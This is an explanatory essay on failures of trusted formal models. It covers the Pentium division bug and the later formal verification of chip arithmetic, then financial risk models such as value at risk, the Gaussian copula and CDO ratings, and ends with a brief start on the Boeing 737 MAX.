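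To pick digits quickly, the Pentium used a lookup table with 2,048 cells. It rounded the remainder down to a multiple of 1/8 and the divisor down to a multiple of 1/16, then read the digit from the matching cell. Intel put 0 in the many cells for remainders that can't occur. Five other cells also held 0 but should have held 2, because the remainders they covered could occur, though very rarely.

### Nine steps to a wrong answer

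The worst known error occurs when the Pentium divides 4195835 by 3145727. Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at another company, found it after working out the Pentium's algorithm from its wrong answers. According to *Undocumented Corner*, the magazine column that introduced his 1995 article, he built a model that predicted which other divisions would fail and confirmed the predictions on a real Pentium.

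Scaling by powers of 2 turns the two numbers into about 1.0004 and 1.4999995 without changing the digits. The division then goes as follows.

| Step | Remainder p | Digit q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 0, but should be 2 |

At step 9 the remainder is 2.63 times the divisor, just inside the limit of 8/3, and only the digit 2 is valid. The chip chopped the remainder to 3.875 and the divisor to 1.4375, and the cell for that pair held 0. The chip therefore subtracted nothing and multiplied the full remainder, 3.9427, by 4, which gives about 15.77. The register holds only numbers between −8 and 8, so 15.77 wrapped around to −0.23. From then on the division ran normally, but as if the remainder at step 9 had been smaller by 4.

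By step 9 the chip has multiplied the remainder by 4 eight times. Losing 4 at that point is the same as losing 4/4<sup>8</sup>, or 2<sup>−14</sup>, from the original 1.0004, so the relative error is about one part in 16,000. The Pentium gave 1.333739 instead of 1.333820. Anyone could check this in a spreadsheet. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a December 1994 article for the chip industry, Gwennap suggested dividing 4195835 by 3145727 and multiplying the result by 3145727. A good processor returns 4195835, but a faulty Pentium returned 4195579, which is 256 too low.

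Five of the 2,048 cells were bad, but the chip almost never reached them. For random numbers, about one division in 9 billion went wrong. Edelman proved that the chip could reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below, and never before the ninth step. He also gave a new proof of a result by Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang that an error can occur only if the divisor has six 1s in a row, in the fifth to tenth binary places.

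### Who left out the 2s?

According to Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), engineers generated the table correctly, but a faulty script dropped a few entries while copying it into the hardware. *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995) repeated this account and added that nobody had checked the copy.

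In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995), the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt suspected a different cause, a mistake in applying a subtle rule about the boundaries between digits. To save time, the Pentium stored each remainder as two numbers that add up to it, and truncated both before adding them for the lookup. The result could be one cell, or 1/8, too low. The designers therefore had to lower some boundaries by 1/8 so that the chip would switch to the next digit early enough. Because 2 is the highest digit, however, the top boundary has to stay at 8/3 of d. If someone lowered that one as well, the cells just below 8/3 of d would wrongly contain 0. In the column used for 4195835/3145727, the region of 2s should reach almost to 4, but it stopped at 3.875.

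Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, gave a third account in *The Pentium Chronicles*. He wrote that the Pentium originally had the same table as the 486, that managers pressed the engineers to shrink it shortly before release, and that the engineers had a proof that the smaller table would work. The proof was wrong, but the testers trusted it and did not test the change thoroughly. If this is true, the Pentium is a clear example of a faulty proof doing harm by reducing testing.

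Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff examined a Pentium under a microscope and worked out the contents of the table from its transistors. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) reported that 16 entries were missing, not five. The other 11 do no harm because, by chance, the rest of the table keeps remainders from reaching them. The edge of the region of 2s closely follows the line that results from wrongly lowering the top boundary, as Pratt had guessed. A copying error would have been unlikely to follow that line. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, and that the "script" was the program that calculated the table using the wrong boundary.

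He also rejects Colwell's account. The 486 divided one bit at a time and had no such table to shrink. The Pentium's table had eight unused rows of circuitry that anyone trying to save space could have removed. Colwell worked in Oregon, while the Pentium team was in California, so he may have heard the story second-hand.

Shirriff's study of the transistors gives by far the best evidence of what was wrong with the table, but it can't show why an engineer drew the wrong line. Terje Mathisen, who helped devise a software fix in 1994, offers another possible explanation in a comment under Shirriff's article. He writes that Intel had proved the bottom half of the table correct and assumed that the top half was its mirror image. Edelman had also noticed that the table isn't symmetric, and that a careless reader of an earlier paper might think it was. But Mathisen cites no document and did not work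 on the design, so it is uncertain whether Intel had any proof of the table, even on paper.

The Pentium's built-in test circuit illustrates the difference between checking a design and checking its specification. It read every cell of the table and computed a checksum. Shirriff notes that this was useless against the bug, because it confirmed that the table held the intended values, and the intended values were wrong. Intel's repair simplified the original design by filling all the unused cells at the top and bottom with 2s, so no division could land on a mistaken 0, and the table's circuit needed about a third fewer rows.

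### Pratt's two lessons

One of Pratt's two conclusions for engineers concerns testing. A common standard requires tests to exercise every part of a system, but nobody writes a test for a part they believe no input can reach. If they are wrong, the tests will miss the inputs that reach it. Random tests don't depend on the tester's beliefs, but finding an error that occurs once in 9 billion divisions takes a lot of luck or time. Shirriff observes that a more frequent error would have turned up before the Pentium went on sale, and a much rarer one might never have affected a customer.

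Pratt also concluded that checking proofs by hand has "negative value", because people make mistakes in such proofs but feel reassured once they finish one, and then see little point in a machine-checked version. This is the Titanic effect that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had described, though Pratt blamed only hand-checked proofs. The worry is reasonable, and VIPER's invalid hand proof supports the part about mistakes. The Pentium supports it less well than Pratt implied. He gave no evidence that anyone at Intel had relied on a hand proof, and the only accounts that mention one are Colwell's, which doesn't fit the hardware, and Mathisen's comment. "Negative value" also seems too strong as a general rule, since a hand proof does harm only if it displaces a better check.

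The bug also made it tempting to distrust the algorithm. Edelman warned readers not to conclude that SRT division is too complicated to test and that chips should avoid it. He compared avoiding it to giving up flying after a plane crash. He thought the mistake was easy to make and hard to catch, and pointed out that nobody laughed at Andrew Wiles when the first version of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a bug.

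### Once in 27,000 years, or once in 24 days

Intel's white paper estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. On 12 December 1994, IBM announced that it would stop shipping its Pentium computers and published an estimate of once in 24 days. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. IBM Research (1994) set out the assumptions behind both.

| | Intel | IBM |
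|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days |

(Nine million days is really closer to 25,000 years, but nothing depends on that.)

Intel assumed that all patterns of bits were equally likely. IBM objected that the numbers people actually use cluster near round values, and that tiny rounding errors turn harmless divisors into dangerous ones. A computer can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out very slightly below 3, and its binary form contains the long run of 1s that the bug requires. In IBM's experiments with sums of dollars and cents, between one in 300 and one in 2,000 of the results were dangerous as divisors. IBM settled on a rate of one in 1,000 and estimated that one in 100,000 numerators would produce an error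 with such a divisor, which makes the chance of an error one in 100 million per division.

IBM assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 4,700 divisions a second while recalculating, and that a user spends 15 minutes a day on recalculation. That makes about 4.2 million divisions a day.

IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of the number of divisions was 4,200 times Intel's. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how many divisions users perform rather than about the chip, and here IBM's case was weak. Gwennap pointed out that spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, and that most of the divisions in a recalculation repeat earlier ones with the same numbers, so those that came out right the first time will come out right again. He also thought that if errors were as common as IBM claimed, many users would have noticed them, and Intel would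 probably have caught the bug in testing. IBM also had a commercial interest, since it made a competing processor, the PowerPC.

Intel also wrongly assumed that the numbers being divided would be random, and Pratt showed that this could make its estimated error rate far too low. He started with a database containing only the number 1 and combined its entries at random by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. About one division in 4 million went wrong, roughly two thousand times Intel's estimate. When he took whole numbers from 1 to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another, about one result in 400 was off by at least a millionth of its value. Shirriff considers such inputs contrived, and argues that people who start with slightly inaccurate numbers have little reason to complain if the answers are slightly off too.

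Intel checked its estimate against 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said the results agreed, according to Halfhill. He thought only an independent survey of many companies could settle the question, and nobody did one. The best evidence from actual use favours Intel. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made the bug public, pointed out that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without reporting the error. He also left two computers with faulty chips in public use at his college and offered a reward to anyone who came across an error they hadn't deliberately arranged, but nobody collected it in five years.

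The arithmetic in both estimates was sound, and the answers depended almost entirely on assumptions about users that neither company had properly tested.

### From an e-mail to $475 million

Nicely taught at Lynchburg College in Virginia and was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he compared results from different computers and spent months ruling out his own program, the compiler and the motherboard. By 22 October 1994 he was sure that the Pentium was at fault. Intel's engineers had found the bug that May or June, before Nicely called attention to it, and had quietly begun to correct it in new chips.

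Nicely phoned Intel's technical support on 24 October. After six days without a useful answer, he e-mailed a dozen people and magazines to ask whether their Pentiums had the same problem. The message spread online, and on 7 November a trade newspaper reported the bug. An Intel spokesman told the paper, "This doesn't even qualify as an errata." CNN covered the story two weeks later.

Intel's replacement policy annoyed people more. On 27 November its chief executive, Andrew Grove, announced that the company would replace chips for customers who did heavy scientific calculation, after discussing each case with them. *Pentium Crosses the Great Divide*, in Dr. Dobb's, reports that users compared this to a car maker selling trucks with bad brakes and then asking each driver how often they brake. On 20 December, eight days after IBM's announcement, Intel gave in and offered a new chip to anyone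 who asked. In January it took a $475 million charge. Gwennap had expected the selective policy to cost less than $10 million.

Nobody polled the public on whether the fault or Intel's response had made them angry, but some indirect evidence suggests it was the response. Nicely listed eight reasons for the uproar, and the first three concern Intel's conduct: it kept quiet about the bug, its support staff didn't know to pass on complaints, and its later response satisfied almost nobody. The newspapers that Dr. Dobb's quotes also focused on arrogance and disdain for customers rather than on the arithmetic. Engineers were more forgiving. Mike Schmit, who had written a book on programming the Pentium, told Dr. Dobb's that the bug did not change his confidence in Intel's engineers.

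Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at certain temperatures and voltages. Intel labelled the faulty chips as suitable only for 16-bit software and kept selling them, and, as Shirriff recounts, people soon forgot about the problem. That fault was arguably worse than the Pentium bug because it was unpredictable. The two cases aren't fully comparable, though, because in 1994 Intel was advertising the Pentium directly to consumers, and complaints spread much faster over the internet than they had before.

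The fault itself also caused some of the anger. Ken Shoemaker, one of the Pentium's engineers, thought people were so angry because the error was easy to reproduce. An owner who typed in Coe's numbers got a wrong answer every time, and found it hard to accept that the problem would take 27,000 years to appear. Intel's handling of the bug probably accounts for most of the anger, but Intel would have had less to mishandle if people couldn't have seen the error for themselves.

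The commercial damage is also unclear. Dr. Dobb's reported that sales of Pentium computers fell by more than 20% in December, but Gwennap wrote late that month that sales remained strong and that Intel's share price had fallen by about 5%. Colwell later suggested that the affair may have helped Intel by making the Pentium name famous and showing that the company would stand behind it. Any trust people lost was in Intel or in computers generally. They had no reason to lose trust in proof, because Intel had never told them it had proved the chip correct.

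### Proofs of division

Verification researchers began studying division almost immediately. Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University published a technical report in 1995 and a conference paper, Bryant (1996), *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, the next year. He used binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent a circuit's output for every possible input. These grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, so they are impractically large for a whole divider. Bryant therefore analysed a single step and checked that a remainder within the permitted range always leads to another within the range. If every step has this property, so does the whole division, but the Pentium's table violated it.

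This kind of check also deals with Pratt's point about unreachable cells. Edelman noted that checking for a correct digit in every cell might reject a good table, because no division uses some of the cells. Whoever writes the checker needs to know which cells those are, just as the Pentium's designers did. A proof has to establish that the cells are unreachable, which a tester can simply assume.

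AMD, Intel's main competitor, was then developing its own Pentium-class processor, the K5. J Moore and Matt Kaufmann of Computational Logic, the Texas company that had reviewed VIPER for NASA, worked with Tom Lynch, who had designed the K5's division algorithm. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1996) covers the core of the algorithm, which approximates 1/d, where d is the divisor, uses this to compute four large pieces of the quotient, then adds and rounds them. The three used the ACL2 proof assistant to prove that the result is correctly rounded for every pair of inputs in the required format, except division by zero.

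The algorithm consists of floating-point additions and multiplications. The proof assumes that the chip performs these correctly and does not verify the circuits that carry them out. It was still a substantial result about a commercial product, and it addressed a real doubt. The journal version, *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (1998), explains that the K5's method did not meet the conditions of the standard theory of SRT division, so nobody could rely on that theory to show the method was correct. Russinoff reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance* that a similar analysis of the K5's square root led AMD to change the chip's microcode, the built-in program that carries out complex instructions.

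Many of the early proofs were about algorithms rather than circuits. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, a later paper on the integer divider of another AMD processor, Russinoff contrasts his work with earlier publications that dealt only with the high-level SRT algorithm. His proof also covers the register-transfer design, the detailed description from which engineers derive the gates. The difference matters for the Pentium because the error was in the chip's table, not in the SRT algorithm, so a proof of the algorithm alone would have succeeded without revealing it.

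### Intel replaces some of its tests

Intel's own formal verification programme grew over several generations of chips. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, trace it back to the Pentium Pro, when researchers verified the floating-point circuits as a one-off project. With the Pentium 4, verification moved into the product team. The Core 2 project extended it to almost all the circuits that process data in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does calculations.

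For the Core i7, the engineers went further and made proof the main check on that cluster. They still ran simulations early on but dropped the usual large campaign of random tests designed to cover every interesting situation. They had to specify more than 2,700 operations, and the work took about 20 person-years. Proof was attractive because a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, and the team's simulations of the full chip ran at two or three cycles per second, about a billion times slower than the finished processor.

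Three bugs in the verified cluster still reached the first physical chips, and full-chip tests had already caught two others. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished verification. In one case, engineers had reused a design and its specification from an earlier project, and the two matched because both lacked a change that the new chip needed. None of the five bugs came from an error in a completed proof, and the cluster had fewer bugs in the first chips than any other. This is good evidence that proof can compete with testing, though it comes from the people who did the proving and covers only one part of the processor. Intel continued to test the rest in the ordinary way.

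The team also automatically translated every assumption behind its proofs into a check, and ran these checks during simulations of the whole chip. Many of the assumptions needed correction.

### Did the bug cause all this?

Intel's engineers tend to trace the company's focus on formal verification to the 1994 Pentium division bug. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) said in a conference talk that verifying arithmetic had been a focus at Intel "ever since". Their paper, *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), describes full verification of execution engines as standard in virtually all of Intel's Core processor projects over two decades. *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a trade blog's report of another Intel talk, gives management's reaction to the bug as "don't ever let this happen again" and dates the first proofs about the floating-point unit to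 1996.

The timing and the choice of target both fit. Kaivola and colleagues explain that Intel's projects usually added formal verification only where a missed error would be visible and costly enough to justify the extra work. Arithmetic clearly qualified after the Pentium bug led to a $475 million charge.

But Intel's work on formal verification seems to have begun before anyone reported the bug in 1994. The title of Limor Fix's history, *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* (2008), implies a start in about 1993. Outside Intel, Cohn had been proving theorems about VIPER in the 1980s, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had called for proof in safety-critical software in 1991. The tools were also improving for reasons unrelated to the bug. The bug alone can't explain why Intel took until the Core i7 to replace a large part of its testing with proof. Kaivola and colleagues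 attribute that step to years of accumulated experience, reusable proofs and methods that could handle a whole cluster.

The bug therefore seems to have made managers willing to pay for chip verification sooner, starting with arithmetic, rather than to have created the practice. The evidence for this is largely the recollections of people who work in verification, and the story suits them. AMD's proofs are a partial check, since AMD had suffered no such disaster itself. It may have turned to formal proof because the cost to Intel had frightened the whole industry, or because chip makers were ready to try it anyway.

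## Why did trusted models of financial risk fail?

While Intel and AMD were proving theorems about division, banks were basing much of their business on mathematical models of prices. The best known is the Black–Scholes model of 1973, which gives the price of an option, a contract that lets its owner buy, for example, a block of shares at a fixed price on a later date. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, explain that the model assumes share prices move at random in a particular way and trading costs nothing. A trader can then hold a mixture of the shares and safe bonds, and keep adjusting it so that it pays exactly what the option pays, whatever the share price does. The option must therefore cost the same as the mixture, or someone could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other.

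The Black–Scholes result is a valid theorem about a model, so it is a formal guarantee in the same sense as a proof about a chip, though most risk models yield probabilities rather than guarantees. Banks run into trouble when they assume that the market behaves as the model does. In October 1987, share prices fell by an amount that is extremely improbable under the model. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a hedging technique based on Black–Scholes. A market can change when enough people trade on the same model, whereas proving theorems about a processor doesn't change how it divides.

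### Twenty-nine bad days

By the late 1990s, large banks were summarising their trading risk in a single number called value at risk. A bank's one-day 99% value at risk is the loss that its model expects it to exceed on only 1% of days:

*P(tomorrow's loss > value at risk) = 1%*

This is easy to test. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed the figure on about 2.5 of them. If the days are independent, the chance of five or more such days is about 11%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 4,000. The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 such days for 2007.

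Bad luck can't plausibly explain 29 bad days. Bad days come in clusters, which makes high counts more likely than the calculation suggests, but a model that doesn't account for this clustering is wrong about something important. Banks usually estimate value at risk from the past few years of prices, so after a long calm period the estimate is still low when prices become volatile again.

Even a perfectly accurate value at risk doesn't measure how much a bank loses on its worst days. A bank that loses $51 million on those days and a bank that loses $5 billion can both truthfully report a value at risk of $50 million. Value at risk is therefore the wrong specification for judging whether a bank will survive. UBS's own inquiry concluded that its investment bank's dependence on the measure had proved "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, published by the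 trade outlet Risk.net. UBS went on to lose SFr20.9 billion in 2008.

### The fund that allowed for error

Bankers already had a warning in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for the option theorem. Its typical trade was to buy a bond that looked slightly cheap, bet against a nearly identical one that looked slightly expensive, and wait for the prices to meet. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had less than $5 billion of its own money and had borrowed more than $120 billion.

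The fund's models assumed that gaps between prices would behave roughly as they had in the past, and that trades in different countries would rarely go wrong together. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and frightened investors sold risky assets everywhere, so the gaps widened at the same time. On 21 August the fund lost about $550 million, although its models implied a typical daily swing of around $45 million. A month later most of its capital was gone, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York prompted 14 banks to put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

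Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who had followed the VIPER dispute, doubts the common account, in which Nobel laureates believed their equations. His book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) reports that the fund saw correlations of about 0.1 or less between its trades and cautiously assumed about 0.3 in its risk calculations. In the crisis the correlations rose to about 0.7, partly because many other firms had copied the trades and now had to sell the same things. The partners knew the assumption was doubtful and allowed for error, but not enough.

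### How correlation spoils a safe slice

Correlation also matters a great deal for a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. A bank pools many loans or bonds and sells slices of the income. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and each higher slice takes losses only after the one below it is wiped out. The top slice is safe unless many borrowers default together.

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist in California, worked out the basic mathematics of such pools in the 1980s. In his model, each borrower's fortunes depend partly on a shared factor, which can be read as the state of the economy, and partly on luck of its own. The correlation ρ sets how much weight the shared factor gets. If a very large pool of loans has the same default probability p throughout, the share of loans that default, L, follows

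*P(L ≤ x) = N( [√(1−ρ) × N<sup>−1</sup>(x) − N<sup>−1</sup>(p)] / √ρ )*

where N(z) is the chance that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below z, and N<sup>−1</sup> reverses this.

Vasicek's model covers one fixed period. David Li, a modeller trained in actuarial science, wanted to know when borrowers would default as well as whether they would. In 2000 he published a solution that used copulas, functions that join separate probabilities into a joint one. Actuaries had been using copulas to price annuities for couples, because the death of a husband or wife raises the chance that the survivor will die too. For two borrowers A and B, Li's Gaussian copula gives

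*P(A defaults by time s and B by time t) = N<sub>2</sub>( N<sup>−1</sup>(F<sub>A</sub>(s)), N<sup>−1</sup>(F<sub>B</sub>(t)); ρ )*

Here F<sub>A</sub>(s) is the chance that A defaults by time s, F<sub>B</sub>(t) is the chance that B defaults by time t, and N<sub>2</sub> is the bell curve for two quantities with correlation ρ. The model uses only ρ to represent how the two defaults are connected.

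Vasicek's formula is enough to show the number's effect. Suppose each loan has a 2% chance of default, and an investor owns a slice that loses money only if more than 10% of the loans default. Then N<sup>−1</sup>(0.02) is −2.054 and N<sup>−1</sup>(0.10) is −1.282.

| Correlation ρ | Value inside N( ) | Chance that the slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.79 | 3.7% |

On average, 2% of the loans default in both rows. The middle column shows how many standard deviations below normal the economy has to fall before the slice takes losses. With the higher correlation, a much milder slump is enough, and the risk rises from about one in 250 to one in 27. The slice will still probably avoid losses, but an investor who paid a price based on the first risk and got the second has been badly overcharged.

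### What the rating agencies assumed

Few buyers of these slices did this calculation. Most relied on credit ratings, which run from AAA at the top through AA, A and BBB to riskier grades. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the three-year default rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's assumed in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to American subprime mortgage-backed securities issued from 2005 to 2007. Subprime mortgages are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

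| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

In the AAA row, the assumed default rate was too low by a factor of 12, but only one security in a thousand had defaulted. The agencies had downgraded many more. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed private mortgage securities up to 2013 and found that the AAA ones had lost 2.3% on average. Subprime AAA securities had lost only 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in the statistics blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies' misrating of AAA securities was modest and doesn't support the usual story of the crisis.

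That is a fair correction, but the worst losses came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities. Banks had bought the BBB slices of those securities, pooled them into CDOs and obtained AAA ratings for most of the result. By MacKenzie's account, more than 80% of the CDOs of this general type issued in 2007 later hit their formal default triggers. They cost Citigroup $34 billion and the insurer AIG $33 billion. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), they accounted for 42% of all write-downs by financial institutions worldwide.

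To rate a CDO like this, an agency needed the correlation between mortgage securities, but it had very little data. Standard & Poor's used 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency estimated the correlation from the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and got about 0.8. They never wrote it up because their method was crude and rating CDOs made from mortgage securities wasn't their responsibility at the time.

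The assumed correlation looked like a technical detail, but it could make a rare disaster seem essentially impossible. With the assumed BBB default rate of 0.488% and a correlation of 0.3, Vasicek's formula puts the chance that at least 56.1% of a large pool defaults at about one in 2.7 million. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about one in 660. This calculation is rough because it treats the securities as identical. The default rate was probably wrong too, because the agencies had estimated it from years in which American house prices almost always rose.

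MacKenzie traces the mistake to how the agencies divided up the work. One group rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for spreading risk over many homeowners in many regions. Another group rated the CDOs and gave them credit for spreading risk over many securities. But there was little risk left to spread by then, because every security shared the main remaining danger, a nationwide fall in house prices. When a CDO was made from slices of corporate CDOs, a single group handled both levels, went back to the underlying debts, and didn't count the benefit twice.

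### The modellers knew

Salmon's (2009) *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster* made Li's formula famous as the one that killed Wall Street. According to Salmon, people ignored warnings about the model's limits because they were making so much money from it. This sounds like a clear example of overconfidence in mathematics.

MacKenzie and his colleague Taylor Spears interviewed 114 people in these markets, including 29 "quants", as finance calls its modellers. Eight of the interviews with quants took place before the crisis, so hindsight couldn't have influenced them. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* that five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four of these opinions were negative, including three from quants who had helped to develop it. One quant called it "fundamentally flawed" and denied that it was a model at all. The fifth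 and most junior defended it as flexible and quick to compute, but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

Doubts about the copula model had a good technical basis. If the model were right, a single correlation would reproduce the market prices of every slice of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). No single correlation ever did, and traders had to put in a higher one for the top slices than for the middle ones. The copula also had no hedge that forces the price to a particular value, which is what made Black–Scholes convincing. Two of the copula's developers thought it predicted prices well mainly because everyone was using it.

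Until about 2005, banks used the copula because there was no good alternative. After that, the main reason was money. A CDO trade might run for ten years, and traders wanted all the expected profit counted in this year's accounts, so that it would count towards this year's bonus. Accountants would allow this only if the bank valued the trade with a credible model, which to them meant the one other banks used. Risk controllers also used the standard model to judge whether a trade was properly hedged, so a trader with a better model would have looked reckless. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that a model's most important role in a bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. J.P. Morgan invented the most popular version of the copula but didn't use it internally until a year later, when everyone else had adopted it.

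The interviews provide only five opinions, and experts talking to a sociologist may like to appear sceptical. Some evidence also points the other way. After an unexpected move in correlations hurt several hedge funds in May 2005, a banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". MacKenzie put that idea to another participant, who replied that "no-one is that stupid".

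The quants' scepticism doesn't settle what caused the crisis, though, because most of the losses were outside their departments. Those departments dealt in corporate debt, and their losses were large but survivable. Other groups built the mortgage CDOs, often with no correlation model of their own. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model it had used and got a blank stare; the firm had relied on the ratings.

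### Belief or bonuses?

If people knew a model was bad and used it because it was profitable, the problem was incentives, and more modesty about mathematics wouldn't have helped much. There is considerable evidence that people did this. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had exploited the rating models, rather than trusting them, by using optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools, generally the riskiest, that would still get large AAA slices.

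The agencies also departed from their own models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs rated by one agency. On average, the share of each CDO rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model implied. CDOs with bigger upward adjustments did worse afterwards, so investors would have been better off if the agency had followed its model more closely. Neither the managers' experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. The agency may have made them to protect its fees, since issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere.

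But incentives don't explain the correlation of 0.3 very well. Standard & Poor's chose that figure in 2001, when subprime mortgages made up less than half of a typical pool, and one statistical estimate from mortgage losses was as low as 0.06. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly saw at the time that 0.3 was dangerously low, although one of his interviewees said that 0.5 would have made the BBB-based CDOs unprofitable, which suggests a motive for choosing a lower figure. The agencies do seem to have loosened their standards for mortgage securities between 2005 and 2007, but by far too little to account for default rates a hundred times higher than they had assumed.

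Some people also bet their own bank's money on the ratings. A trading group at Morgan Stanley had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities, so it clearly expected trouble. It then took on the risk of the top slices of CDOs made from similar securities, and lost $9 billion. That trade is hard to explain unless the traders believed the top slices were safe. UBS also admitted to overconfidence. Its CDO and mortgage teams asked for higher risk limits in 2007 while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime. But Risk.net reported in *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* that the bank also blamed its pay systems when it announced the loss.

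Both explanations seem partly right, for different people. The modellers had little confidence in the copula and kept it because their bonuses and controls depended on it. Investors and managers further from the modelling saw a rating without the assumptions behind it, and many of them trusted it. The financial crisis is therefore weaker evidence for disclosure than it first appears, because many people knew the caveats and this changed very little about what they did.

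### Keeping the models and watching them

In January 2009 two well-known quants, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, published *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto*. It ends with an oath in which modellers promise to remember that "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations," to state their models' assumptions, and to give users no false comfort about the models' accuracy. Derman and Wilmott still thought finance couldn't do without models. Their oath is sensible, but most of the quants whom MacKenzie and Spears met before the crisis already agreed with the sentiment.

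American regulators focused instead on how organisations used their models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on "model risk", the harm that comes from decisions based on wrong or misused models. It treated misuse as seriously as error, so even a sound model was a risk if applied to the wrong product. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, compare predictions with outcomes, and have each model challenged by people who hadn't built it and had enough standing to be taken seriously. The agency specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 knew enough to make such a challenge, but nobody had assigned them to do it.

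In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for how much capital banks need against trading losses. At the 97.5% level, expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. A bank that loses $51 million on its worst days and one that loses $5 billion now get very different figures. If losses follow a bell curve, the change makes almost no difference, since 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. It matters when extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve. But banks still have to estimate those losses with a model, and they have few extreme days to base it on. The committee also kept value at risk for checking models against results, because counting the days that exceed a threshold is much simpler than testing an average of rare losses.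 Several countries have repeatedly postponed the new rules.

Banks kept using the copula too. On some days during the crisis, no correlation could make the model reproduce market prices. Quants had been assuming that lenders always recover 40% of a defaulted debt. They changed the model so that recoveries fall when the economy is bad, and it worked again on most days. MacKenzie and Spears found that banks would rather repair a model that their traders, accountants and risk controllers understood than pay for a new one.

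Despite public anger at the formula, institutions kept using models and supervised them more closely, at least for a while. On 17 April 2026 American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based, which in practice means more scrutiny for the models that could do the most harm. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards. The regulators attribute the change to fifteen years of experience and better modelling, and it's too early to tell whether banks will check their models less. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based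 Approach*, the guidance also explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, which are among the newest models that banks use.

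## How do certified or provably secure systems fail?

Aviation regulators also approve complicated systems partly based on models, including models of how pilots will behave. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down was working as Boeing had designed it.

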